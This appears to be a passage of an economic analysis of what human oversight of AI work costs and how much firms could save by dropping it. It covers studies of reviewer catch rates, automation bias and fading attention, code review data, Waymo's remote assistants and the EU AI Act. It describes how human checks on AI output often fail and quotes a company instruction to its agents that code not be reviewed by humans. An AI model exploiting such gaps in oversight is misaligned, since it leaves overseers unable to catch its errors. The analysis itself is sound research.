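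A firm may also keep checking because it does not know how often its AI is wrong. In one of Lijo's examples, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error in a draft that contains one and ten minutes to fix it, while a missed error loses the firm ten hours. Checking then pays off if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, the firm would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. After it stops checking, it may learn only from customer complaints that a new version of the model makes more mistakes.

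A firm that wants to cut costs may do best to keep some review, because the first minutes of checking usually catch the most errors. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer could look up at most nine figures per brief, and with a single lookup it caught 32% of the planted errors. If a quick check that costs $0.33 per unit caught a third of the errors in the $10 example, it would prevent losses of about $0.67 per unit. An entrant that kept this check would have a unit cost of about $7.87 instead of $8.20. The cheapest rival to an overseen firm may therefore be one with far fewer reviewers rather than none.

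### Harm to people outside the firm

L includes only losses that the firm itself bears, such as refunds, rework, fines and lost customers. It leaves out the harm that faulty advice does to someone who never complains or cannot sue.

Suppose each error that gets through costs the firm $100 and other people $900. Dropping review lets through 12 more errors per 1,000 units, so outsiders lose an extra $10.80 per unit, more than the product costs to make. The entrant still saves $1.80 per unit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this hidden harm a "Trojan Horse" externality and argues for liability rules that make firms pay for it. If firms had to cover the full $1,000 for every error, including those reviewers miss, unit cost in the example would be $17.20 with review and $26.20 without it.

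A saving can be drastic in Arrow's sense and still make society worse off, because Arrow's condition depends on prices and private costs. A firm can meet it partly by shifting costs onto others.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The 60% catch rate in the example is higher than most experiments with plausible-looking errors have found.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to build small features with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that the automatic tests did not detect. Although the researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of 71 defects (39%). Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed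 it, so a higher catch rate probably takes more reviewer time. When they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so a firm can't estimate d by asking its reviewers how well they are doing.

Doctors did no better with messages to patients. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises an experiment in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 messages. Four drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address the errors, which implies a catch rate of 25–35%. They sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

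A wrong suggestion can also lead experts away from an answer they would otherwise have found. Researchers call this tendency to defer to machines "automation bias". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

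Reviewers also object to correct work. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts who assessed AI ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. At the example's error rate of 2%, reviewers like these would catch about 9 errors in 1,000 units and raise 98 false alarms. The time spent dealing with false alarms is part of the cost of review.

Some catch rates are much higher. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of almost nine-tenths. Errors that common gave clinicians good reason to read closely. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one that described procedures nobody had performed, and five of the six physicians who worked with it removed the passage.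 Such inventions are probably easier to notice than omissions, which *For the record* warns are especially hard to spot.

Here is what these catch rates would mean for the $10 unit, with q at 2% and L at $100:

| Catch rate (d) | Reviewers | Net saving per unit | Market elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Inexperienced radiologists | $2.60 | 3.8 |
| 30% | Physicians checking replies to patients | $2.40 | 4.2 |
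| 39% | Programmers | $2.22 | 4.5 |
| 44% | Education experts | $2.12 | 4.7 |
| 60% | The example | $1.80 | 5.6 |
| 88% | Clinicians correcting speech-recognition notes | $1.24 | 8.1 |

The worse the reviewers are, the more an entrant saves by not having any. But even if they caught nothing, the required elasticity would still be 3.3, because the saving cannot exceed the $3 the firm spends on them.

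Most of these experiments planted errors more often than good AI systems now make them, and participants faced no real consequences for missing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Some studies find much less of it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. We can't convert these percentages into a catch rate without knowing how often the advice was wrong, but they suggest that deference to AI is far from universal.

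Better tools may lower the cost of review without helping reviewers catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Faster review would still help a firm that keeps human oversight, because a lower h reduces what an entrant could save by dropping it.

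### Attention when errors are rare

A reviewer whose AI is wrong once in 500 cases reads, on average, 499 correct cases for each error. Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that reviewers' attention fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed in the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

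Firms can try paying reviewers to read carefully. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus whenever the finished work is correct, and would need $3 to make up for the effort of careful reading. With q at 2% and d at 60%, careful reading raises the chance of correct work by only 1.2 percentage points. The bonus would have to be $250 to make the effort worthwhile, on a product that costs $10. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.2%, the bonus would have to be $2,500. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that the required payment grows without limit as errors disappear, provided that pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work. Firms that can observe effort directly, such as by tracking how long reviewers spend on a document, have cheaper options.

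Knowledge at Wharton reports related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that managers may rationally respond by relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps their staff alert. In the formula, a firm whose reviewers have stopped paying attention still pays h, but its d is close to zero, so an entrant that copies everything except the reviewers would lose almost nothing.

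### Can review make the work worse?

The formula leaves out any errors that reviewers introduce into correct work, which would reduce the benefit of review. In the example, reviewers prevent 12 errors per 1,000 units, so the benefit would be gone if they spoiled just 12 of the 980 correct units, or about 1.2%.

Several experiments have found that people add little to an AI's accuracy, or reduce it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which letting the AI decide alone gave better results than combining it with people. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored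 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians were using the model for advice rather than checking its finished work, but the result suggests that they often failed to recognise when it was right.

Court staff may benefit more from working with AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people check whether debt claims meet the legal requirements. The tool raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time for each requirement by more than a quarter. The study compared people with and without the tool, so it can't show whether those using it decided better than the AI would have alone.

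A firm can measure what it saves by dropping human review if it compares the same AI work with and without that review. Most of the research instead compares people who have AI with people who do not, so it doesn't measure this saving.

### What unreviewed errors have cost firms

Public cases show that L can be large. In 2025, in Lacey v. State Farm, a federal insurance case in California, a court-appointed official ordered two law firms to pay about $31,100 for filing a brief with false citations. One lawyer had used AI tools to prepare an outline, and apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

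Suppose checking the citations in a brief costs $500. With L at $31,100, dropping the check saves money only if the check would have caught an error of this kind in fewer than about one brief in 62. The $31,100 includes only the payment, not the value of any clients the firms lost.

The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that the consulting firm Deloitte had agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report cited work that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model. It is unclear how much the original was checked, so the case is better evidence of what an error can cost than of what dropping review costs.

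Neither case gives an average value for L. Both became public because somebody noticed the errors and the consequences were serious. Many other errors probably go unnoticed, or end with an apology and a corrected document. A firm that used $31,100 as its loss for every false citation would overestimate the value of review, unless it multiplied that figure by the chance that a judge or an opposing lawyer would find the error.

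## What share of cost does oversight take where people check individual outputs?

Oversight can account for well over half the cost of a piece of AI work but only a few percent of what the firm spends on its product. Published figures rarely give oversight's share of unit cost (s) directly, so most of the shares below combine a published number with assumptions about wages or other costs. The elasticity each case requires, 1/s, is a minimum because it assumes that unreviewed errors cost the entrant nothing.

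### A bank's customer-service agent

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a 2026 guide for executives, estimates that human oversight typically accounts for 70–75% of the variable cost of running an AI agent on a customer-service task in banking, and tokens for 20–25%. Experts in risk or in the relevant business area often do the checking.

At face value, these shares require an elasticity of only 1.3–1.4. But they come from McKinsey's own analysis, not audited accounts, and the total they are based on excludes cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, which McKinsey counts as fixed costs. It also excludes everything else the bank spends on serving the customer.

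In another example from the guide, a conversational agent that onboards 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000–15,000, and one that onboards twice as many costs $15,000–20,000. The second 2,500 customers therefore add about $5,000, or $2 each. If the 70–75% share applies to this agent too, oversight costs roughly $1.40–1.50 per customer.

McKinsey expects experts to review 10–20% of onboarding runs, so each review would cost $7–15. For that amount, an expert who costs the bank $60 an hour could spend 7–15 minutes on each review, which seems plausible.

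Opening an account takes more than one agent, however. McKinsey's illustration has five to seven agents, several conventional software systems, and two to four human oversight teams. Opening an account this way costs $10–30 per customer, down from $50–150 before the agents. Oversight of one agent would be 5–15% of the new cost. If every agent needed as much oversight as the first, oversight would total $7.00–10.50 per customer. That is 35–53% of the cost if opening an account costs $20, and removing it would be a drastic innovation only if the elasticity of demand were at least 1.9–2.9.

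These percentages would apply to a contractor that sells onboarding to banks. The bank, however, sells accounts, which it has to run for years. Suppose an account costs $200 a year to run and the customer stays for five years. Even $10.50 is only about 1% of the cost of serving that customer, so dropping oversight of onboarding would be drastic only at an elasticity of nearly 100. The bank's full share would be higher, because agents that answer the customer's questions during those five years would also need oversight.

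At the midpoints of McKinsey's ranges, AI cuts the cost of onboarding from $100 to $20 with human oversight still in place. Dropping all oversight would save at most another $10.50. A bank that still onboards customers by hand is therefore in much more danger from AI than one that uses AI with human oversight. The 80% saving over the manual process would be drastic at an elasticity as low as 1.25.

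McKinsey Quarterly's *Is that AI agent worth it?* gives a higher figure, attributing about 60% of an agentic task's cost to repeatedly checking and repairing answers. This isn't the share spent on human oversight, because AI systems do some or all of that work. An entrant that used the same AI without human oversight would still pay for the same machine checking.

### Code review

Software companies record who reviewed each change to their code, so the evidence here is more detailed. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews it before it becomes part of the program.

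*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, about twice as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled roughly 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, cost $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request.

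The study has no data on the hours people spent reviewing, so those have to come from other companies:

- *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) surveyed 100 people and found a median of about three hours a week.
- *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites 3.2 hours a week at Google and 6.4 among open-source developers.
- *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites research from 2013 and 2018 that put review at 10–20% of working time, which is four to eight hours of a 40-hour week.
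- Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. The median respondent reviewed code for 6–10 hours a week. They invited only people who had recently commented on a code change, so the average across all developers is probably lower.

Suppose a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, including benefits and equipment, and works 40 hours a week. Three hours of review a week then cost $1,125 a month, and eight hours cost $3,000. If developers on average review as many pull requests as they submit, the shares are:

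| Review time per developer | Review cost per pull request | Share of tokens and review | Share of all development cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours a week | $25 | 57% | 7% |
| 8 hours a week | $68 | 78% | 19% |

The 7–19% share describes a company like the one He and colleagues studied, where developers still spend most of their time on other work. Dropping review there would be drastic only if the elasticity of demand were at least 5.3 at the 19% share, or 14 at the 7% share. The 57–78% share describes an AI-run firm that employs people only to review code and has no other costs. The threshold there is much lower, at 1.3–1.8. A real firm of this kind would also pay for planning, testing infrastructure and sales. If those costs came to $45 per pull request, the share would fall to 28–51%.

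Three hours a week works out at about 18 minutes per pull request, and eight hours at about 47. The longer time looks too high for this company, because the median change was only 61 lines long and around half of all pull requests were approved without comment. But neither figure includes the time developers spend reading an agent's code before they submit it. If this took another eight hours a week, oversight would rise to 26–38% of development cost.

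The result also depends on how heavily developers use the AI. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a model that divides the cost of AI-written software into tokens, human involvement and infrastructure. He has not yet tested it on real projects, but he cites Anthropic figures of $150–250 per developer per month for typical use of Claude Code. At that level of spending, and with the same number of pull requests, review would be 82–95% of the combined cost of tokens and review. He also cites evidence that an agent can use up to 30 times as many tokens on one attempt at a task as on another, so a firm's oversight share could vary considerably from month to month.

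### How much code do people actually review?

An entrant can't save money by dropping reviews that its rivals no longer do. At the company studied by He et al., the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The reviews that disappeared may therefore have prevented few serious errors. If so, the entrant's net saving would be close to the whole cost of review. But He and colleagues warn that the reversal rate does not capture defects, incidents or code that becomes harder to maintain.

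Human review is even less common in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and the paper's counts imply that a human took part in reviewing only 16%. Maintainers may have looked at others without leaving a comment. Review became more common, at least for a while. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, among repositories with agent-written pull requests, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

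Large companies can also reserve their reviewers for risky changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The merged changes were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. The system accepts only changes it rates low-risk, so this comparison doesn't show that riskier ones could go without human review. It does suggest that a firm can keep human review for riskier changes and cut it elsewhere, which would leave an entrant less to save by removing it entirely.

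Some firms have eliminated human code review. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The Linux distribution Debian, by contrast, requires human review of every pull request. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of developers said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level questions such as design and intent. To the extent that reviewers now decide what the program should do, they are doing production work, and an entrant without reviewers would need someone else to do it.

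### Professional work from many occupations

*GDPval* (2025), the OpenAI study cited earlier on review time, estimates that an expert's own work costs an average of $361 per task and that reviewing an AI's attempt costs $86, both based on median wages. Before any review, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert, which implies a cost of about $0.76 per task.

If a firm reviewed every AI draft and delivered them all, review would be 99% of the combined cost. Hardly any firm could have done that with GPT-5, because graders preferred its draft in only 39% of cases. If the expert redid the other 61%, the average task would cost $307, and review would be 28% of that, with the redone work counted as production labour.

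The expert probably wouldn't need to redo every losing draft. Other experts who judged a sample of those drafts most often found them acceptable but weaker than the human version, and about 29% of their verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only 29% of the losing drafts, a task would cost $151, and review would make up 57% of that. Dropping review would then be drastic at an elasticity of 1.8 or more, compared with 3.6 if the expert redid every losing draft.

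These shares leave out the costs of premises, management and finding clients. If such costs added $150 to each task, the 57% share would fall to about 29%. The review time is also approximate, since GDPval measured how long experts took to grade a draft for the study. Someone preparing the work for a client might take more or less time.

At the rates above, about 18% of GPT-5's drafts would be bad or catastrophic. If reviewers caught every one, dropping review would lower the firm's costs only if each such draft that reached a client cost the firm less than about $850, little more than twice the value of the expert's own work. An entrant that dropped review in 2025 could easily have ended up with higher costs than firms that kept it. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which raises the break-even loss.

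Review also limits how much time AI can save. Lijo calculates from GDPval's figures that GPT-5 could make an expert who reviews every draft at most 3.6 times faster, even if no draft needed redoing. An entrant without review could deliver in minutes. Some customers would pay more for that speed, a benefit that oversight's share of cost doesn't measure.

### Translation

A computer can translate a document for almost nothing, and agencies often pay a translator to correct the result, which is called post-editing. Plitt and Masselot (2010) timed 12 translators at the software company Autodesk, who got through 74% more text per hour when post-editing than when translating from scratch. Machine translation has improved a lot since then, so post-editing should now be quicker.

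Suppose a translator can translate 300 words an hour from scratch and costs $40 an hour. At the Autodesk rate, post-editing 1,000 words takes 1.9 hours and costs $77. Machine translation at $20 per million characters adds about 12 cents. With another $40 for project management and sales, post-editing is 66% of unit cost. If better software has made post-editing three times as fast, the share is 39%. The elasticity needed is 1.5 at the slower speed and 2.6 at the faster one.

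Few other kinds of work have both such a high share of cost going to oversight and so many potential buyers at a lower price. But post-editing is mostly correction, and a client who pays for it wants the corrected text. An agency that drops it is selling a worse product, at least for contracts and medical instructions. The raw translation may be good enough for an online shop that only wants foreign customers to get the gist of its product reviews. That shop was probably never going to hire a post-editor, so selling to it doesn't take a customer away from agencies that do post-editing.

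### Lawyers' review of documents

In a large lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and lawyers may read hundreds of thousands of them to decide which ones qualify. In *Where the Money Goes*, a study for the research institute RAND, Pace and Zakaras (2012) examined the cost of handing over documents at eight very large companies. The lawyers' review accounted for about 73% of the cost, and collecting and processing the documents accounted for the rest.

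This 73% went mostly to lawyers sorting the documents themselves, which is production labour rather than oversight. If AI does the sorting, oversight consists of checking its decisions, and the cost depends on how many the lawyers check.

Suppose a case involves 100,000 documents and lawyers review each one for $1.20, or $120,000 in all. If that is 73% of the total cost, collection and processing cost about $44,000. Now suppose AI sorts the documents for $10,000 and lawyers check 10% of its decisions at $1.20 each. Their review then costs $12,000, or 18% of the new total, and removing it would be drastic only if the elasticity of demand were at least 5.5. If lawyers still read every document after the AI, their share would be 69% and the elasticity needed would be about 1.5.

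A firm that reads everything twice has gained nothing from the AI, so it would have a strong reason to move to sampling. An entrant without lawyers would then compete against sampling, which is cheaper than full review. Demand is also unlikely to respond much to price, since a company discloses documents only when a court or an opponent requires it.

### Clinical notes and content moderation

When AI drafts the notes of a medical consultation, a clinician normally has to check and sign them. In the simulations described earlier, editing a draft took an average of 4.5 minutes. If the consultation takes 20 minutes, editing is 18% of the clinician's time. If clinicians' pay is half of the clinic's costs, editing is 9% of unit cost, and removing it would require an elasticity of 11 to be a drastic innovation. The share for oversight alone is smaller, since the 4.5 minutes include rewriting.

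A clinician would still have to see the patient if the check were dropped. Oversight would take a much larger share of cost in a service where AI conducted the consultation and a clinician only approved the outcome. If the approval took 4.5 minutes at $2 a minute and everything else cost $10, oversight would be 47% of unit cost. An elasticity of demand of 2.1 would then be enough to make removing oversight a drastic innovation, though probably only patients who pay for themselves would respond that strongly to price.

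Social media companies use AI to find posts that break their rules, and people decide many of the difficult cases. Facebook said in October 2021 that it was on course to spend more than $5 billion on safety and security that year. That was about 7% of the roughly $71 billion in total costs that its parent company, Meta, reported for 2021. The safety budget also covered engineers, security staff and moderators who worked from users' reports, so human review of AI decisions was only part of it. Even if the whole budget had been oversight, removing it would have been a drastic innovation only if the elasticity of demand were at least about 14.

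Oversight would take a much higher share of cost at a contractor that sells moderation decisions to platforms. Suppose that for every 1,000 posts, its AI costs $1, people check 2% of the posts at 25 cents each, and other costs come to $2. Human checking then costs $5 out of $8, or 63%, and the elasticity needed is 1.6. If people checked only 0.2% of posts, the share would be 14% and the elasticity needed would be 7.

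### The EU's estimate for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that time spent on this oversight would cost an organisation using such a system about €5,000–8,000 a year, depending on the use. It assumed an average high-risk system would cost around €170,000.

If the system lasts five years, it costs €34,000 a year, and oversight is 13–19% of the combined cost of the system and its oversight. The elasticity needed is then between 5.3 and 7.8. Oversight would be a smaller share of a firm's whole unit cost, which includes other expenses. A lender that used the system for 10,000 loan decisions a year would pay €0.50–0.80 per decision for oversight. If each decision cost the lender €10 in total, oversight's share would be 5–8% and the elasticity needed would be 13–20.

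At €40 an hour, the Commission's estimate pays for 125–200 hours of work a year, or 45–72 seconds for each of the lender's decisions. Nobody could reassess a loan application in that time. The estimate fits an employee who monitors the system and looks into unusual cases. A firm that checked every decision properly would spend far more. The estimate was also a forecast, made before any firm had to comply with the law. If monitoring takes the same number of hours however many decisions the system makes, it is a fixed cost and doesn't enter Arrow's price condition.

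### The shares compared

All the shares above half come from firms that sell little besides AI work and the checking of it, or that check nearly everything. Before counting any losses from errors, those savings would need an elasticity of demand of 1.3–2 to be drastic. The Cairo estimates for Uber are in that range, though they were probably too high for a whole market. The estimates for ride-hailing in Houston and for AI tokens are below it. Where AI work is one input among many, oversight's share of cost is usually below 20%, so the elasticity needed is above 5.

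| Work, and the cost used as the total | Oversight share | Elasticity needed | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank service agent: variable run cost | 70–75% | 1.3–1.4 | Consultancy's own analysis |
| Bank onboarding: whole job | 5–53% | 1.9–21 | Derived from the consultancy's illustrative figures |
| Bank account over five years: onboarding oversight only | About 1% | About 100 | As above, with an assumed account cost |
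| Software: tokens and review | 57–78% | 1.3–1.8 | One company's records, self-reported hours from elsewhere, assumed wage |
| Software: all development cost | 7–19% | 5.3–14 | As above |
| Professional tasks: AI, review and redone work | 28–57% | 1.8–3.6 | AI developer's study with grading times and median wages; no overheads |
| Translation: agency's unit cost | 39–66% | 1.5–2.6 | Small test from 2010; costs assumed |
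| Legal documents: cost of production | 18–69% | 1.5–5.5 | Cost study from 2012; AI process assumed |
| Clinical notes: clinic's unit cost | At most 9% | At least 11 | Editing times from simulations; other costs assumed |
| Content moderation: platform's total cost | At most 7% | At least 14 | Company's figures for 2021; all safety spending included |
| High-risk system under the AI Act: cost per decision | 5–8% | 13–20 | Official forecast from 2021; volume and total cost assumed |

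## What share does it take where one person supervises many machines, or AI runs the business?

The cost of checking grows with output when a person reviews every invoice or pull request. If one person supervises forty machines instead, a single wage is spread across all forty. Robotaxi companies organise their remote staff this way, and Waymo has published enough about its own for a rough estimate of the share.

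### Waymo's remote assistants

People in remote centres help Waymo's driverless taxis with unusual situations such as a blocked lane. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026. The fleet had 3,000 vehicles, which each week drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides.

Seventy people on duty for all 168 hours of a week make 11,760 agent-hours. That is at most about 1.8 minutes per ride.

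The wage is harder to estimate. ZipRecruiter (2026) gives an average of $22.22 an hour for American jobs that match the phrase "remote waymo autonomous vehicle", but these may include other kinds of jobs. About half the agents work in the Philippines, where pay is presumably much lower, while benefits and supervision raise the cost of the American half. If an American agent cost $35 an hour and a Philippine one $9.50, the average would again be about $22. At that rate, remote assistance costs 65 cents per ride.

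Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, which is investor research, puts Waymo's cost at about $1.40 a mile. The cars drive about ten miles for each ride, including the miles without a passenger, so a ride costs about $14. That seems plausible given the average revenue of $15–17 per trip in City News Service's *China's Robotaxi 'Profit Milestone' Depends on How You Calculate It*. Remote assistance is then 4.7% of the cost of a ride, and removing it would be drastic only if the elasticity of demand were about 21 or higher.

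Both inputs could be wrong in ways that raise the share. Sacra's figure may cover only miles with a passenger on board. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that such miles made up about 52% of Waymo's California total in the third quarter of 2026. At that proportion, a ride would cost about $7.30.

Agents may also cost more than $22 an hour. The website Live in the Future estimates remote assistance at $1,867 per vehicle per year, which equals 70 salaries of $80,000 (about $38 an hour) divided among 3,000 vehicles. But keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes at least 294 people working 40 hours a week. At $80,000 each, they would cost $7,840 per vehicle per year, or $1.13 per ride.

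| Cost of an agent per hour | Total cost of a ride | Remote assistance share | Market elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 | $14.00 | 5% | 21 |
| $38 | $14.00 | 8% | 12 |
| $22 | $7.30 | 9% | 11 |
| $38 | $7.30 | 15% | 6.5 |

Even the last row requires an elasticity about three times as high as the Cairo experiment implied for Uber.

### Agents who advise but do not approve

The table counts all of the agents' time as oversight, but much of it probably isn't. A Waymo car sends an agent a query when its software flags a situation as ambiguous. The agent replies with information or a suggested path, and the software can reject the suggestion. Nobody watches the car continuously or approves its decisions.

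Other American companies described similar arrangements after Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about their remote staff in February 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that the specialists who support Aurora's driverless trucks can only give information or advice, and that a truck that gets no reply should still be able to pull over safely. Motional and May Mobility described something closer to oversight, because their agents can approve a plan that the vehicle proposes. Driving a car remotely is production labour, and Tesla said its staff can do this as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

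Waymo's agents also check whether cars are clean, and a specialised American team deals with the police and arranges towing after collisions. An entrant would still need somebody to do these jobs. The agents' remaining work is mostly helping with situations the software can't confidently handle alone, and Waymo says in its reply that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. Waymo has therefore already given up most of what this comparison means by human oversight, so a rival trying to undercut it would have little oversight left to remove.

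The rival might even have higher costs. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote team helped a car during 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter, or about 4 per 100 rides. If remote assistance costs 65 cents per ride, that is about $16 per stop, roughly what Waymo earns from one trip. Dropping the agents would save money only if a stop without help cost the company less than $16 on average. A stop that ends with a refund and a technician sent to fetch the car would cost several times as much. The calculation is rough because it combines worldwide staffing in February with stops in California in the summer. It also leaves out requests that don't involve a stop, and including them would make the agents more valuable.

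Remote help can also cause errors. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies had all assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

### Waymo in late 2026

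By September 2026 Waymo had more than 3,800 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*. Waymo had 70 remote agents on duty at one time, which the article misreports as the total it employs. If the number on duty hasn't changed, each agent now covers 54 vehicles, up from 43. If the team has grown in line with the fleet, about 89 agents are on duty and each still covers 43.

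Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars needed less help per mile than before and that it expected this trend to continue, but the California data don't show it yet. Hubbard found 4.9 assisted stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. Stops per 100 rides rose from about 3.3 to 4 because the cars drove more miles without passengers. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, especially as Waymo had suspended freeway driving for part of both.

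More empty driving increases the remote help needed per ride, but it also adds wear, charging and vehicle time. If help per mile stays the same, remote assistance remains about the same share of unit cost.

Most of the people who keep the fleet running do production work rather than supervise the cars. Jalopnik describes depots with about 70 workers each, roughly the number of remote agents Waymo had on duty worldwide. One handler, who earned $29 an hour, parked and charged the cars and downloaded their data.

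### From one person per car to one for forty

Staffing ratios are hard to compare because companies keep them private. All seven companies that Senator Markey asked refused to say how often their remote staff step in. Waymo also treats its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although the totals it publishes imply about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty.

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, told CNBC in November 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15–20 driverless cars. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) cites a much higher figure from the *New York Times*, 1.5 workers per car, which probably includes other operations staff. Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, but have since loosened the rule.

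By Waymo's February figures, its fleet had 504,000 vehicle-hours a week for 400,000 rides, or 1.26 hours per ride. Having one person watch each car around the clock, at $22.22 an hour, would therefore add $28 to each ride. Dividing the $28 by the number of cars per person gives the cost at other ratios. The table keeps all other costs at $13.35, the part of the $14 estimate that isn't supervision.

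| Cars per person on duty | Example | Human cost per ride | Share of unit cost | Market elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A monitor in every car | $28.00 | 68% | 1.5 |
| 3 | China's former rule | $9.33 | 41% | 2.4 |
| 15–20 | Cruise in 2023 | $1.40–1.87 | 9–12% | 8–11 |
| 43 | Waymo in February 2026 | $0.65 | 5% | 21 |

The first row is somewhat too high, because a parked car needs no monitor, but a separate estimate is close to it. In Live in the Future's *A Car With No Steering Wheel Will Start Charging Passengers Monday*, a person who sits in a Tesla robotaxi and watches the road costs $0.46 a mile, and the car itself costs $0.28. The monitor is 62% of the total, so removing that person would be drastic at an elasticity of 1.6.

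Nearly all of the saving comes from having each person look after more cars. A company that goes from a monitor in every car to Waymo's ratio cuts its cost per ride from about $41 to $14. Its rivals could then remove their last remote agents and save only another 65 cents per ride. If reducing oversight ever cut the cost of a robotaxi ride drastically, it was when companies took the monitors out of the cars, and those companies still employ people to help.

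Chinese companies have made the same change. City News Service reports that their robotaxis no longer carry safety staff and rely on remote monitoring. The results of Pony.ai, one of the largest Chinese operators, suggest why they needed to. *PONY AI Inc. Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026) gives quarterly robotaxi revenue of $12.1 million and a fleet of 1,975 vehicles, or about $6,100 per vehicle. The true figure was somewhat higher, since the fleet was growing and many cars had not worked the whole quarter. With one operator for every three vehicles around the clock, each vehicle would need 728 hours of supervision a quarter. Even at an assumed $5 an hour, that would cost about $3,600, well over half of the $6,100. At Waymo's ratio it would cost about $250. Pony.ai says that better technology lets its operations teams support larger fleets, but the announcement doesn't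 give a ratio.

These estimates count only time on duty. At May Mobility, an agent's 8.25-hour working day includes 80 minutes of breaks. If a company pays for those breaks, an hour on duty costs 19% more, which would raise Waymo's share from 4.7% to about 5.5%.

Regulators could also raise oversight's share of costs again. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Senator Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate and is working on legislation. A legal minimum of one person for every three cars would make oversight a large part of the cost of a ride, but no company could lawfully undercut its rivals by dropping it.

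### Shops run by an AI agent

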